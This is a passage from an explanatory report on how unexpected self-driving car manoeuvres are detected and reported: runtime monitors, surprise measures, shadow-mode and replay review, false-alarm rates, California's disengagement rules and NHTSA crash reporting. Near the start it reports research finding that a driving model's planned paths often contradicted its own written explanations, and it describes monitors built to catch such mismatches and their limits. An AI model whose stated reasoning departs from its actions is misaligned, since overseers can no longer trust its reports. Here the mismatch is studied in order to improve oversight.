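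*Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) presents monitors that check whether each path planned by Nvidia's Alpamayo 1.5 carries out the manoeuvre stated in the model's written explanation. Of 150 explanations, 50 were unreliable, mostly because they described the scene incorrectly. In 26 of the other 100 cases, the path contradicted or departed from the explanation. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 consistent ones.

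The researchers' best monitor gave a language model the planned path and where it lay relative to the lanes. Its F1 score, which combines the share of real mismatches it caught with the share of its flags that were right, ranged from 0.65 to 0.82 depending on the language model, and false alarms were common. The two unsafe but consistent paths are a harder problem, because each matched its explanation and the researchers had judged the stated manoeuvre safe, so there was no mismatch for a monitor to catch.

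### Monitors for the car's response

An out-of-distribution score depends only on the scene, so it stays the same whether the car responds well or badly. Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, use pairs of responses to show the difference.

| Scene | Appropriate response | Anomalous response |
|---|---|---|
| A stop sign printed on a billboard over a highway | Keep driving | Brake to a halt |
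| A fire hose in use, lying across the lane | Stop and wait | Drive over it |

One monitor uses a vision-language model, which can interpret video and answer in words. The model receives part of a clip, ending before the decisive moment, and selects what the car should do: continue, slow, stop or wait. The monitor then compares that choice with what the car did and flags a mismatch. The comparison is coarse because "continue" and "slow" count as compatible, so the monitor would not flag a car that slowed down for no reason.

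Adejumo and colleagues tested the monitor on 235 computer-generated clips, 110 of which showed an inappropriate response. It caught 77% of the inappropriate responses and passed 88% of the appropriate ones. When the same language model judged each clip in a single step, it caught only 54% of the inappropriate responses but passed 93% of the appropriate ones.

In a second run, with decision times marked by hand, the monitor caught 65 of 70 cases in which the car reacted to something harmless, but only 19 of 40 in which the car ignored a real hazard. The language model had to recognise the hazard before it could flag the car's response as wrong, so it was prone to the same error.

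Speed is another limitation. The median clip in that run took 46.9 seconds to process on a data-centre chip, and a car at 30 mph travels about 630 metres in that time. A monitor that slow is useful only for later review. Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, got a smaller model to respond in about half a second by storing its numbers at lower precision. That would be fast enough to check the scene once or twice a second and trigger a fallback. But with a different low-precision format, the model's recall (the share of anomalies it caught) fell to 10.6%.

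### Measuring surprise

To measure how unexpected a manoeuvre is to other road users, engineers need a model of what those road users expect. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues at Waymo used a neural network, trained on real traffic, that gives probabilities for where each vehicle will be over the next few seconds.

Their paper applies several measures to those forecasts. Bayesian surprise is the divergence between an observer's beliefs before and after an observation. If P(x) is the probability of outcome x beforehand and P(x|y) is its probability after observing y, then:

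Bayesian surprise = sum over all x of P(x|y) × ln[P(x|y) / P(x)]

Suppose a driver is following a robotaxi towards a green light when the robotaxi brakes sharply.

| What the robotaxi does next | Before braking | After braking begins |
|---|---|---|
| Continues through the light | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Slows but keeps moving | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Stops in the lane | 0.01 | 0.80 |

The three rows contribute −0.14, 0.08 and 3.51, for a total of about 3.44 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Nearly all of the surprise comes from the outcome whose probability rose from 1% to 80%. If the braking had left the driver's beliefs unchanged, the total would have been zero.

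A simpler measure, surprisal, is −ln P(x) for the outcome that occurs. It is 4.6 if the robotaxi stops and 0.1 if it continues. Surprisal can be calculated only once the outcome is known, whereas Bayesian surprise rises as soon as the forecast changes. When a car starts to brake sharply, it is still close to its expected position, but its predicted position a few seconds later is already very different.

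Bayesian surprise also has a weakness. The paper's example is a car on a highway with its turn signal on. If the driver behind thinks a lane change and a forgotten signal are equally likely, Bayesian surprise is ln 2, or about 0.69, when the car changes lanes, although nobody would be astonished. The researchers therefore devised a measure called Antithesis, which counts only outcomes that were improbable beforehand and have become more likely. Its value is zero for the lane change and about 3.58 for the braking robotaxi.

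Dinparastdjadid and colleagues demonstrated the measures on two recordings of other vehicles near Waymo's cars. One vehicle cut in suddenly, and the other stopped abruptly during a right turn. Two examples are too few to establish an error rate. The researchers suggest also using the measures to evaluate self-driving cars, since predictability is part of good driving.

Forecasts used to detect surprising manoeuvres should represent other road users' expectations. The car's own planner would be a bad source, because its forecasts would rarely differ from its plans. A manoeuvre can also be illegal without being surprising, if the offence is common. School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* quotes a 2025 survey estimate of 39.3 million illegal school bus passes in a year. A robotaxi's illegal pass might be fairly predictable to a model trained on such traffic.

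### Reviewing drives afterwards

Offline review can use more time and computing power than the car has while driving, as well as records of what happened next. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system called the Critic, which automates part of this work by evaluating the cars' driving and identifying weaknesses.

One way to review a planned path is to compare it with a good human driver's path through the same scene. The usual measure is average displacement error, the mean distance between the two paths at matching times. In *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) examined how well this measure reflects safety in 151 difficult scenes from a Waymo dataset. Human reviewers judged whether each planner's departure from the driver's path added a threat, such as a possible collision or a failure to give way.

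One research planner, Poutine, added at least one threat in 65% of the scenes, and another, RAP, did so in 51%. But Poutine had the smaller average error over five seconds, at 2.44 metres against RAP's 2.62. The average doesn't account for direction, and an error of half a metre towards an oncoming lorry is worse than one of two metres into an empty lane. The percentages are not crash rates, because the reviewers counted any plausible extra risk and the scenes were deliberately difficult.

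Language models without special training could not replace the reviewers. Two of them scored 50% and 55% when judging whether a path added a threat, which is close to guessing. A small model trained on human judgements reached 83%, although the test set was small.

Another method is to run a second planner that doesn't control the car, which Tesla calls "shadow mode". In a letter quoted by Automotive Testing Technology International, the company describes running features in the background of customers' cars and comparing their decisions with what the drivers did. A large disagreement marks a recording as worth reviewing. A driverless taxi has no human driver to compare with, but a developer can run a new software version in the background alongside the current one.

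When the two plans differ, either may be right, and sometimes both are. The silent planner's decisions are also never carried out. If it would have changed lanes but the car stayed in its lane, the recording cannot show how traffic would have reacted. The comparison is most informative in the first moments after the plans diverge.

When a test driver takes over, engineers use counterfactual replay to estimate what would have happened otherwise. They put the recorded scene into a simulator and let the software keep driving. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains that Waymo did this for each disengagement to look for collisions and near misses, then added the event to a library for testing later software. The simulation is more realistic than an invented scene because it covers only a few seconds and starts from real behaviour.

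The simulation's result can still depend on small details. Suppose a car is travelling at 11 metres per second (25 mph) when the driver takes over, with a pedestrian standing in the lane 20 metres ahead. If the simulated software starts braking half a second later, at 5 metres per second squared, the car stops after 17.6 metres. If it waits a full second, the car hits the pedestrian at about 12 mph. The simulator must also predict whether she would have stepped aside. Waymo acknowledges that future models may give different outcomes for the same event.

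Replay can also reveal needless caution. *The State of Modeling, Simulation, and Data Utilization within Industry* (2019) describes a Waymo simulation of a four-way stop where the real car had stopped for a pedestrian by mistake. The display showed the simulated car running new software, with a dashed outline marking where the real car had been. Driverless cars have no test driver who could mark the moment to replay by taking over, so engineers must use other triggers to find it.

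### A thousand false alarms for every real event

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when the events it looks for are rare enough. Suppose that one clip in a million contains a bad manoeuvre. A detector catches 99% of bad clips and wrongly flags 0.1% of good ones. In a million clips:

True flags: 1 × 0.99 = 0.99

False flags: 999,999 × 0.001 = about 1,000

The detector raises about a thousand false flags for each true one, even though it classifies about 99.9% of clips correctly. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in a million for half the flags to be true.

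The effect of a false flag depends on whether it sends a clip to a reviewer or makes the car brake. If Waymo's cars average 15 mph (an assumption), 6 million miles a week make about 144 million ten-second clips. The detector would catch about 143 of the 144 bad ones and raise 144,000 false flags a week. At 30 seconds a clip, 30 full-time reviewers could check them all. But if every flag made a car brake, each of the fleet's 4,000 cars would brake needlessly about five times a day. Uber's engineers suppressed braking at Tempe because they feared such false alarms.

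Current monitors are much less accurate than the one in this example. Adejumo and colleagues' monitor wrongly flagged 12% of appropriate responses. At that rate, the fleet would produce about 17 million false flags a week and need about 3,600 reviewers. The false-flag rate would probably be lower in ordinary driving, because the test clips were full of deliberately confusing objects.

A second check can reduce the number of false flags. If another detector caught 99% of the bad clips among the first detector's flags and wrongly flagged only 1% of the good ones, about 1,440 false flags would remain, or ten for each real event. The second detector would remove far fewer false flags if both make the same mistakes, such as flagging the same oddly lit billboards.

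The 99% detection rate is also hard to verify, because engineers can measure it only on bad manoeuvres they already know about from crashes, complaints, earlier flags or staged tests. A kind of mistake that has never triggered a flag or a complaint will be missing from the test set, so the detector's score will not reflect it.

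## What did disengagement reports record, and why did California replace them?

A test driver who takes the wheel may have noticed a mistake that the car's monitors missed. In 2014 California began requiring companies to report such takeovers, called disengagements. The yearly reports became the best-known public measure of how well self-driving cars performed. The California DMV ended the reports in April 2026 and now collects several narrower counts, some of which cover commercial robotaxis for the first time.

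### What companies had to report

The California Code of Regulations, in *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, defined a disengagement as a switch out of self-driving for one of two reasons: a detected fault in the technology, or a situation in which safety required the test driver to take over at once. For a car with nobody at the wheel, the second condition was that the safety of the car, its occupants or the public required the deactivation.

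A driver who switched to manual to park at the end of a shift therefore had nothing to report. Many other takeovers were harder to classify. Suppose a car drifts towards a parked van and the driver steers away with a metre to spare. She can't know whether the software was about to correct the drift. The company had to decide whether safety had "required" her to act, and the rule gave no test for this. One company might report every takeover by a nervous driver, while another might replay the scene in a simulator, find that the car would have missed the van, and report nothing.

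Companies filed reports by 1 January each year, covering the twelve months to the end of November. For each disengagement, they gave the type of road, whether a driver was aboard, and who or what had switched the system off (the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger). They also listed the miles each car had driven in autonomous mode each month.

The rule required companies to describe the cause of each disengagement in free text that a non-technical person could understand, covering matters such as weather, road works and collisions. They often used stock phrases instead. Waymo's early reports, for example, attributed disengagements to a "perception discrepancy" or an "unwanted maneuver of the vehicle". The second phrase is close to a definition of an unexpected manoeuvre, but it doesn't show whether the car swerved, stopped or turned the wrong way.

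The rule did not require reports to include the time of day, the coordinates, the car's speed or the software version. The reports also came out late. The DMV announced the last set on 20 February 2026, nearly 15 months after the earliest events in it.

### The last year of reports

Companies with testing permits drove more than 9 million miles on California's public roads between December 2024 and November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026). About 4.19 million of those miles were driverless, according to the California State Assembly's hearing background paper *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). CollisionWeek's *California Reported Total Autonomous Test Vehicle Mileage Down by Half* (2025) gives the previous year's total as 4,498,066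 miles, 552,895 of them driverless.

The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog used the final reports to rank companies. Its *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* lists average miles between disengagements as 60,000 for Zoox, nearly 20,000 for Waymo and fewer than 700 for Nuro. Nuro drove less than 160,000 test miles, so its average implies somewhat more than 200 disengagements.

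These figures exclude commercial service, because companies did not have to report disengagements by cars running under a deployment permit, which a company needs before it can charge fares. The exemption grew more important as robotaxis moved from testing to commercial service. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, 32.3 million of them with passengers, according to the California State Assembly.

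The California Legislature's 2024 bill, *CA AB3061*, would have required companies to report disengagements in both testing and deployment from July 2025. The exemption was still in force in February 2026.

### What researchers learned from the reports

The early reports gave researchers their first view of failures across several companies. *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2018) analysed 5,328 disengagements and 42 crashes from 144 cars that had driven 1,116,605 autonomous miles, or about one disengagement every 210 miles. It attributed 64% of the disengagements to the machine-learning systems that perceived the road and made driving decisions. The analysis relied on the companies' own descriptions, so the percentage partly reflects how each company worded its causes.

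Early reports also recorded how long drivers took to take control, which the later version of the rule did not require. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, found an average of 0.83 seconds, in which a car at 30 mph travels about 11 metres. Drivers reacted more slowly as they accumulated autonomous miles, which the researchers interpreted as growing trust in the system. This makes takeovers harder to use as a measure of the software, because a driver who trusts the system may intervene later or not at all.

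Favarò, Eurich and Nader (2018) studied the reports from 2014 to 2017. They described the data as fragmented and pointed to shortcomings in the regulations.

Banerjee and colleagues' data contain about 127 disengagements for every crash, but that ratio cannot show which takeovers prevented a crash. Sometimes the disengagement itself is dangerous. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign within 2.5 seconds of its driving system shutting down. According to an explanation quoted in the California State Assembly paper, the software's diagnostic check caused the crash, probably by treating a harmless rounding difference as a sign that the car's position was wrong.

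### Why miles per disengagement misleads

The California DMV warned that the reports were not designed for comparing companies. For example, if Company B's software is twice as good as Company A's on every type of road, B could still report more disengagements per mile because it does most of its testing in cities.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway miles | 90,000 | 20,000 |
| Freeway miles per disengagement | 10,000 | 20,000 |
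| City miles | 10,000 | 80,000 |
| City miles per disengagement | 500 | 1,000 |
| Total disengagements | 9 + 20 = 29 | 1 + 80 = 81 |
| Overall miles per disengagement | about 3,450 | about 1,230 |

On the overall figure, A looks nearly three times as good as B.

Differences in caution and reporting can widen the gap. Suppose B tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt, which doubles its disengagements to 162, and reports them all. A replays its 29 takeovers in a simulator and reports only the three that would have ended in a collision. A then reports about 33,000 miles per disengagement and B about 620, so A appears more than 50 times better even though its software is worse.

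Average miles per disengagement can also make careless testing look better than careful testing. Operators who take over early make testing safer but lower the average, while an inattentive operator, like the one at Tempe, produces few disengagements until something goes badly wrong. A company's average can also fall as its technology improves, because once its most reliable cars move into commercial service, their miles no longer count, and the remaining test miles may come from new hardware in unfamiliar cities.

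Nuro's drivers may well have intervened more often because its software was worse, but harder routes or a lower threshold for reporting could also explain Consumer Watchdog's figures. The annual reports did not contain enough detail to distinguish between these explanations.

### What the reports were good for

Despite these faults, the reports could inform the public about mistakes that don't appear in crash records. If a test driver stops a car from turning into the path of a tram, there is no crash to record, so the disengagement report might be the only public record of the mistake.

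Companies also had to file these reports every year, whether or not the year had gone well, and the state released all companies' results together. Comparing one company's reports over time was safer than ranking companies against each other, provided that its routes, driver training and reporting policy had not changed much. For example, a sudden rise in disengagements attributed to road works would have given a regulator good reason to ask questions.

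The free-text causes were vague, but better instructions could have improved them. California could have kept the reports and added coordinates, speeds and a stricter definition. An earlier draft of the new rules kept disengagement reporting, but the DMV removed it after companies objected.

### The rules of April 2026

The new rules took effect on 28 April 2026. California DMV issued them in two documents, both titled *Order to Adopt*, one for testing and one for deployment. A company's reporting duties depend on its permit, and California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out the schedule.

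| Report | Testing with a driver | Driverless testing | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failures | Monthly | Not required | Quarterly, where a human must be ready to take over |
| Vehicle immobilizations | Not required | Monthly | Quarterly, for Levels 4 and 5 and automated driving services |
| Braking events | Monthly | Monthly | Not required |
| Miles driven | Monthly | Monthly | Quarterly |
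| Collisions | On the federal schedule | On the federal schedule | On the federal schedule |
| Police notices of noncompliance | Within 72 hours of receipt, or 24 if urgent | Same | Same |

Companies send the DMV the same collision reports that they file under the federal Standing General Order. They must keep doing so even if the federal government withdraws the order.

#### System failures

The full name is "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". It means a malfunction, in the ADS or elsewhere in the vehicle, that prevents the ADS from reliably performing its part of the driving on a sustained basis. The definition includes cases where performance is "degraded or inhibited".

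During testing, companies must report every case in which a test driver took over in response to such a failure. They can no longer leave one out on the grounds that a simulation predicts the car would have been safe without the takeover. The new reports are also more precise, giving the date, the time and coordinates to four decimal places (about 11 metres). Companies still describe the cause in plain language, but they must also use set categories such as software, hardware, weather, construction and the actions of other road users.

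#### Vehicle immobilizations

An immobilization is a stop in an active travel lane when a driverless car cannot continue and someone must retrieve it or drive it, at the scene or remotely. A stop of any length counts. The report gives how long the car was stopped, in minutes, the attempts to move it and how it left the lane. It also records whether the car was on rail tracks, blocked an emergency vehicle or interfered with an emergency scene. Another field covers pile-ups, in which several of a company's cars block a lane within 50 metres of each other.

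Before these rules, the DMV learned of immobilizations only from social media and news reports, according to the California State Assembly paper. The new count will still leave out most long stops. Of Waymo's 1,593 stoppages during the San Francisco power cut, only the 60 or so that ended with someone retrieving the car would clearly qualify. A car that blocked a junction for ten minutes and then drove off on a remote assistant's advice would not meet the definition.

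The reporting fields don't make it clear enough when a car counts as immobilized. One option for how the car left the lane is "moved by command issued by the remote assistant", but a car that can drive away on such a command seems not to have been immobilized. If companies interpret this differently, their counts can't be compared, which was also a problem with the old disengagement reports.

#### Braking events

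A company must report braking by the ADS that meets all of these conditions:

- the car's speed falls by at least 3 metres per second (6.7 mph);
- the deceleration exceeds 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second;
- the road has a speed limit of 35 mph or more.

Braking at exactly 5 metres per second squared for half a second slows the car by only 2.5 metres per second, which is too little to count. The car must brake slightly harder or longer, for example at 6 metres per second squared for half a second. A stop from 30 mph in three seconds is too gentle to count.

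The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department limited the reports to faster roads because unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision there. The department also wanted to avoid collecting many reports of harmless stops, which could mislead the public. The limit excludes many city streets, where robotaxis do much of their driving.

Each report includes the type of object that triggered the braking, how far away it was and how fast the car was closing on it. The object type can be "no recognized object". That entry will be useful for finding phantom braking, but it may also cover real hazards that the software failed to identify, like the woman the Cruise car struck.

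Companies do not have to explain each braking event. The DMV had proposed that companies applying to change a driverless testing permit describe the causes of their braking events and what they had done about them, but it dropped the idea because people would have had to review the events by hand. A computer can fill in the remaining fields, which makes monthly reporting practical, but the DMV has to ask about causes separately.

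#### Police notices

Since 1 July 2026, police officers who see a self-driving car appear to break a traffic law have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the company. The notice gives the alleged violation, the time, the place and the car's number plate, and confirms that the automated system was engaged. Officers who think the driving was dangerous can mark the notice for priority review.

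This is the only new report that begins with an outsider watching the car, so it could capture a manoeuvre that the software did not detect as unusual, such as a smooth turn through a red light. But an officer has to be present and may choose not to issue a notice. Harmless but unusual manoeuvres that break no law do not qualify.

The DMV also does not receive every notice directly. If an officer issues one without stopping the car, the officer must send the DMV a copy. After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice in the car, and the DMV depends on the company to pass it on. The California State Assembly paper raises this problem and notes that the notices carry no specified penalty.

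### Was the DMV right about the old reports?

The DMV wrote in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that the old rule had covered "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions", and so had not provided meaningful safety insights. Companies had argued that disengagements were less closely linked to safety than system failures or immobilizations, and the department agreed.

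That description is wrong because the old rule covered only detected failures and takeovers needed for safety. The DMV's February 2026 press release was more accurate, describing disengagements as takeovers because of "a technology failure or other concern".

The department's argument about precautionary takeovers is stronger. A driver may take over before knowing whether safety requires it, and a careful company may report the event to avoid breaking the rule. The reports could therefore contain many takeovers that prevented nothing. But this is as much a reason to clarify the definition as to abolish the reports, and the companies that wanted them abolished were the ones that had to file them.

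The new definition also has an important weakness for unexpected manoeuvres, because it depends on a "malfunction" and a car can drive badly without one, as at Tempe. If a test driver in California had taken over in time to prevent a similar crash, the old rule would have required the company to report the takeover, because it was plainly needed for safety. Under the new definition, the company could argue that the software had performed as designed and that there was no system failure.

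The DMV might reject that argument. A system that cannot recognise a pedestrian is arguably not performing the driving task reliably, and the cause categories include construction and other road users, which suggests that the department expects reports of more than broken parts. However, the words "on a sustained basis" support the argument, because a single bad decision may last two seconds. Companies must now judge whether a mistake was a malfunction, instead of whether safety required a takeover. This may be harder to judge, especially for a learned planner, which has no written rule to compare with its behaviour.

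### Which odd manoeuvres still escape?

The table applies both sets of rules to some typical cases. It leaves out collisions, which companies must report separately.

| Manoeuvre | Old rule | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| A test driver takes over because the software has misjudged a pedestrian | Reportable if safety required the takeover | Reportable if the misjudgement counts as a malfunction |
| A test car brakes hard for nothing on a 45 mph road, and the driver does not take over | Not reportable unless the system switched off because of a failure | Reportable if it meets the braking threshold |
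| A commercial robotaxi does the same | Not reportable | Not reportable |
| A commercial robotaxi blocks a lane until someone comes to drive it away | Not reportable | Reportable |
| A commercial robotaxi blocks a lane for five minutes, then continues on remote advice | Not reportable | Not reportable |
| A commercial robotaxi passes a stopped school bus | Not reportable | Reportable if an officer issues a notice |

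The new rules are a clear improvement for cars that get stuck in commercial service, but they are weakest when a commercial robotaxi does the wrong thing and keeps moving. A car can drive between cones into a closed freeway lane without braking hard, stopping or hitting anything. Yet the DMV considered driving through construction zones serious enough to bar Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026, as CBS News reported in *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

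The DMV has other ways to find out about such events. It can demand information about any incident that suggests an unreasonable risk, including incidents it learns about from the public or other agencies. It can also request camera footage and records of the car's speed, braking and steering commands. This information can be far more detailed than a disengagement report, but the DMV gets it only after someone has alerted it to the problem.

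Monthly reporting began on 26 August 2026, and the first quarterly reports were due by 30 September. The reporting sections set deadlines for companies to file reports but none for the DMV to publish them. Companies must also supply copies with the information they consider confidential redacted, and justify each redaction. How much the public can learn from the new data will depend partly on whether companies redact the locations, causes and counts.

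## What do crash databases capture, and what do they miss?

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes of automated and Level 2 vehicles anywhere in the United States. The order is also the source of the collision reports that California receives. NHTSA publishes the results, which are the main national source on self-driving crashes. They are a much weaker source on odd manoeuvres, because companies don't have to report a manoeuvre unless it leads to a crash.

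### Who must report, and when

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) has been in force since 16 June 2025. As of May 2026, it applied to 106 listed carmakers, developers, equipment suppliers and fleet operators. Private owners do not have to report crashes. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

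The order defines a crash as a physical impact between a vehicle and another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. The company's car counts as involved, even if it touches nothing, when its steering, braking or other behaviour contributed to another vehicle's collision, or when somebody alleges that it did.

A crash is reportable only if the automated system was engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the crash began and the end of the crash. A failed attempt to switch it on also counts. This means a company can't leave out a crash just because the system handed back control right before impact. At 30 mph, a car covers about 400 metres in 30 seconds.

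The table shows which crashes companies must report and how soon.

| Result of the crash | ADS | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody dies or goes to hospital for treatment | Five days | Five days |
| A vehicle strikes a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Five days | Five days |
| An air bag deploys in any vehicle | Five days | Five days |
| A tow truck removes any vehicle | Five days | Not required |
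| Property damage will probably exceed $1,000 | Monthly | Not required |
| Damage is smaller, but the car struck something or was the only vehicle involved | Monthly | Not required |
| Damage is smaller, and another vehicle struck the car | Not required | Not required |

The five days are calendar days and start when the company learns of the crash. Monthly reports are due on the 15th of the following month. If the company learns important new information after filing a five-day report, it must update the report on the same monthly schedule.

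The earlier version was stricter. Companies had one day to report the most serious crashes and ten days to send an update, according to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*. Cruise faced the one-day deadline in 2023, when its first report left out the dragging. NHTSA dropped that deadline because its own follow-up often began several days later, and because most companies contacted it directly about notable crashes anyway.

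The 2025 amendment also ended reports of Level 2 crashes whose only serious result was a tow-away. It dropped most duplicate reports of one crash by several companies, as well as monthly reports from companies with nothing to report. The change that matters most for unexpected manoeuvres is in the last row of the table, because companies previously had to report every ADS crash, however minor. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) explains that the agency wanted to filter out many incidents in which another vehicle hit a stationary self-driving car, because such reports had seldom helped its investigations. But this could also filter out crashes in which the self-driving car had stopped for no good reason and was hit from behind.

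### The order's status in late 2026

The order runs for three years from 24 April 2025. To collect the data, NHTSA also needs approval from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews federal paperwork. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, nobody has to answer a federal information request that lacks a valid OMB number. OMB last granted a three-year approval in March 2023, and NHTSA applied for another three years in May 2026.

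Most of the 14 public comments supported renewing the order but asked for changes. NHTSA left the order unchanged. It declined to collect reports of near misses, saying they would add to companies' workload, and also declined to add fleet mileage.

NHTSA plans a separate rule to make the order permanent. The proposal was still on the government's regulatory agenda in July 2026, according to Sidley's *The Department of Transportation’s 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026). NHTSA had earlier announced that it would consider requiring companies to report fleet numbers and miles travelled, and perhaps a wider range of incidents, according to the law firm Honigman. The 2025 amendment and the agency's reply to the comments both moved away from collecting more data, so a permanent rule may well keep the present gaps.

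### Five invented events

The events below all happen on a public road in the United States with the system engaged. In all but the fatal crash, nobody is hurt, no air bag deploys and no vehicle needs towing.

| Event | Robotaxi | Level 2 car | Information about the manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car scrapes a bollard while leaving a kerb, causing $300 of damage | Monthly report | No report | The object struck and the damaged area; any reason for the error would be in the narrative |
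| The car swerves into the next lane for no visible reason, and another driver brakes in time | No report | No report | None |
| The car stops at a green light, and a van hits it from behind, causing $3,000 of damage | Monthly report | No report | A stopped car with rear damage; only the narrative could show that the stop was needless |
| The car fails to give way, and a motorcyclist dies | Five-day report | Five-day report | The severity, the movement before the crash and a narrative, possibly incomplete at first |
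| The car drives 300 metres the wrong way along an empty one-way street | No report | No report | None |

Small changes to the facts alter some of these results. If the van causes only $800 of damage, the robotaxi's needless stop does not appear in the federal data. If the other driver avoids the swerving robotaxi but hits a parked car, causing $3,000 of damage, the company must report the crash even though its own car made no contact. But the company must first learn of the crash, and a robotaxi that has driven on may have recorded no obvious sign of a collision behind it.

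The wrong-way drive is potentially the most dangerous of the four events without a death, but it produces no federal crash report. In California, it might lead to a police notice if an officer saw it. The bollard scrape must be reported, although it endangered nobody. The severity of the outcome determines which events enter the database, and that severity depends partly on who else was on the road.

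### What a report contains

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* offers the reports as downloadable spreadsheets, with one file for ADS crashes, one for Level 2 crashes and one for cases where the type of system is unclear. Each row gives the company, the vehicle's make and model, the month, the type of road, what the vehicle hit and whether police investigated. The public version leaves out the day of the crash and the last six characters of the vehicle identification number.

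Most of these fields describe the circumstances and results of a crash. The form also asks how the car was moving beforehand and whether it was inside its ODD, but the answers don't show whether a stopped car had a reason to stop there. Any explanation the company gives is usually in the narrative, a free-text account of what happened before, during and after the crash.

The narrative may also be wrong or incomplete. Companies must report allegations before verifying them, because NHTSA wants notice while the evidence is fresh. The agency checks police reports, news coverage and complaints for missing information but does not require independent verification of each report.

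Counting rows can overstate the number of crashes, because one crash can take up several rows. If two companies each report a crash and each files an update, it takes up four rows. NHTSA adds an incident number to link them, but missing or incorrect details can break the link. In earlier reports, some companies also misclassified Level 2 systems as ADS, or the reverse. The new thresholds also complicate comparisons between years, since a drop in minor crashes after June 2025 could come entirely from the rule change.

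### Redacted narratives

Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the name of the software version, whether the car was inside its ODD, and the narrative. In the narrative, they must mark the specific words they consider confidential. The text stays hidden until NHTSA's chief counsel rules on the request.

Through 2025, Tesla had its crash narratives redacted from the public files, while Waymo generally let readers see its accounts. When The Washington Post sued NHTSA for the withheld information, Tesla told the court in 2025 that disclosure would harm it commercially because competitors could use the details to judge how well each version of its hardware and software performed.

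The argument for confidentiality has some force for the software version, because a rival could count the crashes for each release. It is much less convincing for a description such as "the car turned left across the path of an oncoming van", which any witness could have written. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) accepts that some technical details deserve protection but argues that companies should rarely be able to hide the circumstances of a crash on a public road.

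Redaction mainly prevents people outside NHTSA from checking the agency's work or noticing a pattern. Without the narrative, an outside researcher may be unable to tell a needless stop from a normal one. NHTSA can read the full narratives, so it can still find a defect.

### Crashes the company never hears about

A robotaxi operator monitors its fleet and usually learns of a crash quickly. The maker of a privately owned Level 2 car may depend on the owner, a lawyer or a newspaper to find out about one, and it has no duty to report a crash it does not know about.

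Consumer Reports describes two fatal crashes from an NTSB investigation of Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system. Ford learned of one, in San Antonio, from a social media post two weeks afterwards. It learned of the other, in Philadelphia, a month later, when NTSB investigators contacted the company. Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate the system, but had not designed the data link to transmit crash information.

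This makes counts of Level 2 crashes misleading. Suppose two makers each have 100 reportable crashes. One maker's cars automatically transmit air bag deployments, so it learns of 90, while the other relies on customers and learns of 30. The first appears three times as dangerous because it learns of more of its crashes. Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to require reports from any maker with the technical ability to detect its cars' crashes, which would remove the advantage makers now get from not looking for them.

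Even complete counts would not give a crash rate, because companies do not have to report their fleet size or mileage. If one operator has 40 crashes in 20 million miles and another has 10 in 1 million, the second has a quarter as many crashes but five times the rate. NHTSA regards the order as a source of early warnings about possible defects and says it did not design the data for comparing companies. It can request mileage when it opens an investigation.

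### Struck from behind

From the start, self-driving crash data has shown a pattern of other drivers running into the back of the cars. Waymo's 2020 safety paper covered 6.1 million miles in the Phoenix area. Besides replays of test drivers' takeovers, it described 18 actual contacts with other vehicles, people or objects. Fourteen were rear-end collisions, and in all of them the other vehicle struck the Waymo.

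When a robotaxi is hit from behind, the usual explanation is that the human driver was following too closely or looking at a phone. A robotaxi can be hit this way after braking for a real hazard, when it can do little to avoid the crash, or after braking for a shadow. Police would often blame the driver behind in both cases, so legal fault doesn't show whether the robotaxi behaved oddly.

Insurance claims have the same weakness. In 2024, Di Lillo and colleagues, from the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, examined liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles. They found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than for human drivers. This is good evidence that Waymo's cars seldom cause crashes that their insurer has to pay for, but weaker evidence about needless stops, because when a stop leads to a rear-end crash, the insurer of the driver behind usually pays.

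To tell the two kinds of rear-end crash apart, an investigator needs to know what the car was reacting to and whether a good driver would have braked as hard. The investigator could determine this from sensor recordings, but the federal form does not require them.

The new damage threshold makes the pattern harder to follow. Suppose a fleet has 100 minor crashes a year, and in 60 of them another driver hits the robotaxi from behind. If 35 of those 60 cause less than $1,000 of damage, they no longer need to be reported. The share of rear-end strikes in the data then falls from 60% to 38% (25 of 65), even though the cars' driving hasn't changed.

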